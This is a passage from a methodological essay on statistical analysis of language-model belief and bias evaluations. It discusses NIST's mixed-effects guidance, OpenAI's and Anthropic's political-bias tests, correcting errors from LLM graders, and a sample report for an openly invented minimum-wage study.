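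Tools such as *QSTN* can generate many of the necessary variations automatically. In one experiment, Kreutner and colleagues compared asking 16 questions in a single prompt with asking each in a new conversation. For Llama 3.3 70B, the single prompt brought the distribution of answers within demographic groups about 8% closer to that of real people. For one of the smaller models, separate questions worked best, so the effect of a design choice in one language model does not reliably predict its effect in another.

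The results in a specification curve are not a random sample, so adding ten minor variants of one method would shift the median without adding evidence. All the specifications should estimate the same quantity, because a curve that mixes the default assistant's belief with an average over personas will look unstable even if both estimates are exact. Differences between wordings average out, so they belong in the mixed-effects model. The curve is more useful for choices whose effects don't average out, such as answer format.

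| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How precise is the average belief, allowing for new personas and wordings? | Mixed-effects model or two-way clustered errors |
| How widely does the belief vary between personas? | Mixed-effects model |
| What does one persona believe, given only a few answers? | Partial pooling |
| Does an essay change the belief, in logs where users chose the persona? | Within-group estimator or Mundlak's regression |
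| Does the essay affect some personas more than others? | Random coefficients |
| Which of several options does the system choose, and how does that vary between personas? | Mixed logit |
| What answer does the average user get? | Multilevel regression with poststratification |
| Would another reasonable analysis give a different result? | Specification curve |

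## What evaluation reports state and what they leave out

Methods for grouped data help readers only if evaluators use them and state which contexts their intervals cover. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3), a guide to analysing AI tests with mixed-effects models. It deals with tests that have right and wrong answers, but much of its reasoning also applies to estimating beliefs.

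### Accuracy on one test and on similar questions

Keller and colleagues distinguish a language model's accuracy on the questions in a test (benchmark accuracy) from the accuracy it would have on all the similar questions the test could have included (generalized accuracy).

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a language model always gets the same 100 right and the other 100 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, because every run gives the same score. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the model instead had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error for both kinds of accuracy would be 3.5 points after one run and 1.1 points after ten.

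The guide uses results from 22 language models on three tests, GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, compares ways of calculating 95% intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this gave intervals much wider than necessary, because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty even though the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals were valid but still the widest. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and a mixed-effects model narrowed them further.

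All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy. The mixed-effects model gave more precise estimates because it makes additional assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice of estimand can also change a conclusion.

The simple interval for benchmark accuracy is too wide here, and the naive interval in the invented minimum-wage study is too narrow, because neither matches the estimand.

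### Variation between and within questions

A mixed-effects model also divides the variance in test results into variation between questions and variation across repeats of the same question. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard. A set of language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions than results on Formal Fallacies did, but less when the same question was repeated. Adding questions would therefore be relatively more useful for measuring skill at the table problems, while adding repeats would be relatively more useful for Formal Fallacies.

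The fitted model also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder than physics or biology ones for the 22 language models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or some of the labels are wrong. A belief study could similarly use estimated wording shifts to decide which wordings to check, because they may not mean the same as the others.

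NIST's analysis treats the question, not the persona, as the random factor. If a researcher applied this analysis unchanged to the default assistant's answers to 20 wordings, the interval would allow for new wordings but give no information about other personas. Adding a random effect for persona would fix this, and NIST's distinction would then apply to personas too. In the invented study, the standard error is about two and a half times as large for the population of personas as for the 30 chosen ones. A report that gives an interval therefore needs to state which of the two the interval covers.

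### Broader guidance on testing

NIST has also drafted more general advice on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. It announced the first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. By early December, it had not listed a final version among its AI standards announcements.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as counting two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the hypothetical sampling of test questions. The draft also warns that an analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format, which can introduce random or systematic variation. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as overall statistics. Evaluators following the draft would therefore mention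 prompt format as a limitation, but a belief study should give it its own variance component.

The Princeton researchers ask NIST to also recommend reporting the variance between runs and testing how results change when instructions are reworded. They tested 14 leading language models as agents, running each task five times. The agents often handled real faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded a request. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers are recommending their own measures and call their findings preliminary, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a more accurate new system will also give more consistent answers.

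A third document, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first guidance on best practice. *Best Practice* advises outside evaluators to run several trials per question and to report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals. It describes averages alone as insufficient, and tells evaluators to keep full logs and record the system's version, provider and settings.

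The Network advises evaluators who rewrite prompts to reduce refusals to do so on separate questions from those in the final results. This advice is also useful for belief studies. In a study of 50 claims, a researcher could use ten to try out wordings and answer formats, and leave those ten out of the published estimates. Otherwise the researcher may unintentionally keep the wordings that give the expected answer.

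However, the Network's guidance is mainly about capability. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to respond in a particular way and would normally include belief studies. It also excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow its advice on uncertainty by reporting an interval based on a single persona, without estimating how other personas would answer.

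### Political evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic

Of the measures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, tests of political bias come closest to measuring beliefs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) each describe one. The table compares the information in the text of the two posts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

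| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| What varies within a topic | Five political slants | Nine kinds of task, each with two opposing sides |
| Assigned personas | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| System prompts | Not stated | One or none for each system |
| Repeats of each prompt | Not stated | Not stated |
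| Interval | None in the text | Mentions confidence intervals without explaining what they cover |
| Results by context | By slant and by type of bias | None in the text |

OpenAI wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking graded each reply from 0 to 1 for political bias. Of the five types of bias, the closest to stating a belief was presenting political opinions as the system's own. It was also among the most common. The systems showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones.

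Reporting results by slant is a strength of this evaluation, because an overall average would have hidden the difference between slants. In a mixed-effects model, the slants would be fixed effects and the topics random effects. However, the questions differ in content as well as slant. One asks what role the US border plays in security and humanitarian concerns, and another asks why the government doesn't use the military to stop an invasion. A careful person might answer these differently, so some of the variation between slants could be reasonable.

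OpenAI reports "worst-case scores" of 0.138 for its older system o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. It doesn't explain in the text how many cases it tried, or whether the scores come from the worst slant, the worst run or something else.

OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. This is the right population for measuring what users receive, but it includes replies about unrelated topics such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, up to 10% of those could still be biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the rate is low partly because slanted political questions are rare. A rate among political conversations would be easier to interpret.

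Anthropic's evaluation gives a system two requests from opposing sides, such as arguing for a policy and arguing against it, and compares the replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97% of pairs even-handedly, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The evaluation measures fairness more than belief, because a system could hold a strong view and still write two equally good essays. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid volunteering its own opinions on contested political topics, so a direct study of Claude's political beliefs would probably have many missing answers.

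If the 1,350 pairs were independent, the ordinary 95% interval for a score of 95% would extend about 1.2 points either side. But they may not be independent, because each topic supplies nine pairs, and a system that favours one side of a topic in an essay may also favour it in a joke. If results within a topic had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow to about 1.9 points. Anthropic rightly treats the top four systems as similar. It also warns that results may fluctuate somewhat beyond the reported intervals from one run to another. Running the whole evaluation a few times would show how large that fluctuation is.

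None of these margins accounts for changes in the system prompt. Anthropic tested the Claude models with the system prompt from its own chat service, which includes instructions to be even-handed. Grok 4 and Llama 4 had their own system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none. The results therefore can't separate the effect of a model from that of its system prompt. Anthropic says system prompts can have an appreciable effect on even-handedness. A company that builds a product on Claude with its own system prompt would want to know how large this effect is, and measuring it would require testing each model with several system prompts.

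The scoring also removes some of the variation. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of replies, and a pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns more than a 50% probability to the replies being similarly helpful. A system whose pairs all received 55% would score 100%, and one whose pairs all received 45% would score zero. Publishing the average probability as well would show whether a gap between two systems is real or mostly an effect of the cut-off.

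Results also vary with the choice of grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance when most pairs are even-handed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.55. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers can repeat the test with different graders and system prompts.

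Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, but the text included no uncertainty intervals. If the test used the same 1,350 pairs, the one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The same post describes a test that did use several wordings. To check whether Claude would search the web for current information, Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions about the US midterm elections in three versions each. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. These rates combine the three versions, so readers can't tell whether the failures to search came from certain questions or certain wordings, though the design could separate the two. The versions also don't always mean the same thing. One example asks who is running in the midterms, and another asks who has "officially filed to run".

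### The case against fuller reporting

The most practical objection is cost. The Network accepts that outside evaluators often have limited money and staff, and leaves open which practices they should put first. For long conversations or agent tasks, where each run is expensive, evaluators may be unable to afford testing dozens of personas. For short questions, though, they can often measure the spread by dividing the same number of answers among several prompts. Anthropic could have divided its 1,350 pairs at random among 30 system prompts, with 45 pairs for each. At a score of 95%, the standard error for each system prompt would be about 3 points, which is too large to rank the prompts but small enough to reveal large differences. Anthropic would still need a separate run with the usual system prompt to estimate the standard product's score precisely.

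Others object that mixed-effects models are fragile and that simpler methods do well enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package for small evaluations. Arawjo considers generalized linear mixed models hard to fit to small data sets, and used simulations to find which simpler methods give trustworthy intervals with fewer than 100 items. The package chooses a method automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also warns that bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by repeatedly resampling their data, are often inaccurate in small samples.

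This objection is partly right. In the invented study, averaging each persona's 100 answers gives nearly the correct standard error, and the standard deviation of those averages is 0.96, close to the true persona value of 0.95. Averaging works less well when each persona gives few answers. With 300 personas answering two wordings once each, the standard deviation of the raw averages would be about 1.10, because it includes wording effects and chance. A mixed-effects model can separate these from the differences between personas. With fewer than 15 personas, neither approach can estimate the spread between personas well, and it is better to list each persona's average.

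A report can give the plain average next to the mixed-effects model's estimate, and a large difference between the two would alert readers to a problem. The simple interval also relies on assumptions. If it comes from a single persona, using it for other personas assumes that they would answer the same way.

Arawjo's work also suggests that some evaluators have a more urgent problem than personas. When a language model grades the replies, its errors can produce false findings, even if it agrees well with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo therefore advises researchers never to run statistical tests directly on the grader's scores. A method called prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to correct them:

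1. Average the grader's scores for all the replies.
2. Have people rate a random sample of the same replies.
3. In that sample, subtract the grader's average from the people's average.
4. Add the difference to the result of step 1, and allow for its uncertainty in the interval.

Suppose a grader judges 95% of 1,350 pairs to be even-handed. In a sample of 100 pairs, it accepts 94 and people accept 88, with disagreements on ten pairs. Subtracting the 6-point difference gives a corrected score of 89%, with a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 1.2 before the correction. More human ratings would reduce this margin much faster than more prompts would. A belief study avoids the problem if it asks the model for a probability and reads the number directly.

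The remaining objection to reporting a range across contexts is that readers want one number, but a range adds only one line. The full table of variances for every test can go in a data file, since it would make a system card, the document that describes a new system's abilities and risks, unreadable. A card has to cover dozens of tests, and one of Anthropic's gives political bias and even-handedness about two pages. The more serious problem is that two companies with different lists of personas would publish ranges that aren't comparable, and readers would probably compare them anyway. A shared public list of personas and system prompts would largely solve this, even if it didn't represent real use.

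### A sample report

The results of the invented minimum-wage study would fit on one page. Suppose the default assistant also answered each of the 20 wordings five times, and 84 requests to the assigned personas at first returned no readable probability. The report could then read as follows.

> As the default assistant, the language model gives a 73% probability, averaged over wordings, that a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduces teenage employment (95% interval: 68–78%). With a typical assigned persona, it gives 69% (61–76%), averaged over wordings and personas. The researcher calculated both averages in log-odds and converted them to probabilities. The plain average of the personas' stated probabilities is 66%. Both intervals allow for new wordings, and the second also allows for new personas. Personas differ widely, and about 95% of them should lie between 26% and 93%. The wordings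 represent neutral English versions of one question. The personas come from a library that consists mainly of occupations, so they don't represent the personas that users choose. Their answers may be role-play, and the researcher does not treat them as the language model's own belief. The study did not vary the earlier conversation or test behaviour. Thirty personas, drawn at random from the library, answered 20 wordings five times each at a temperature of 1, and the default assistant gave 100 answers. Every answer came from a new conversation. The standard deviation between personas is 0.95 in log-odds (95% interval: 0.76–1.28). Among the personas' answers, persona accounts for 60% of the variance, wording for 7%, the interaction between them for 13% and repeats for 20%. After partial pooling, a tenants' organiser has the lowest estimate, 25% (20–30%), and a restaurant owner has the highest,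 93% (91–95%). A sample of 300 personas would probably include more extreme ones. Of 3,084 requests to the assigned personas, 84 (2.7%) returned a refusal or an unreadable reply, with no more than six from any one persona. All 84 produced a number on the second attempt. Replacing those numbers with 1% would lower the typical persona's figure to about 66%, and replacing them with 99% would raise it to about 71%. The data file contains every prompt and reply, including refusals, with the system's version, provider, settings and dates. The researcher has also published the analysis code and the plan written before data collection.
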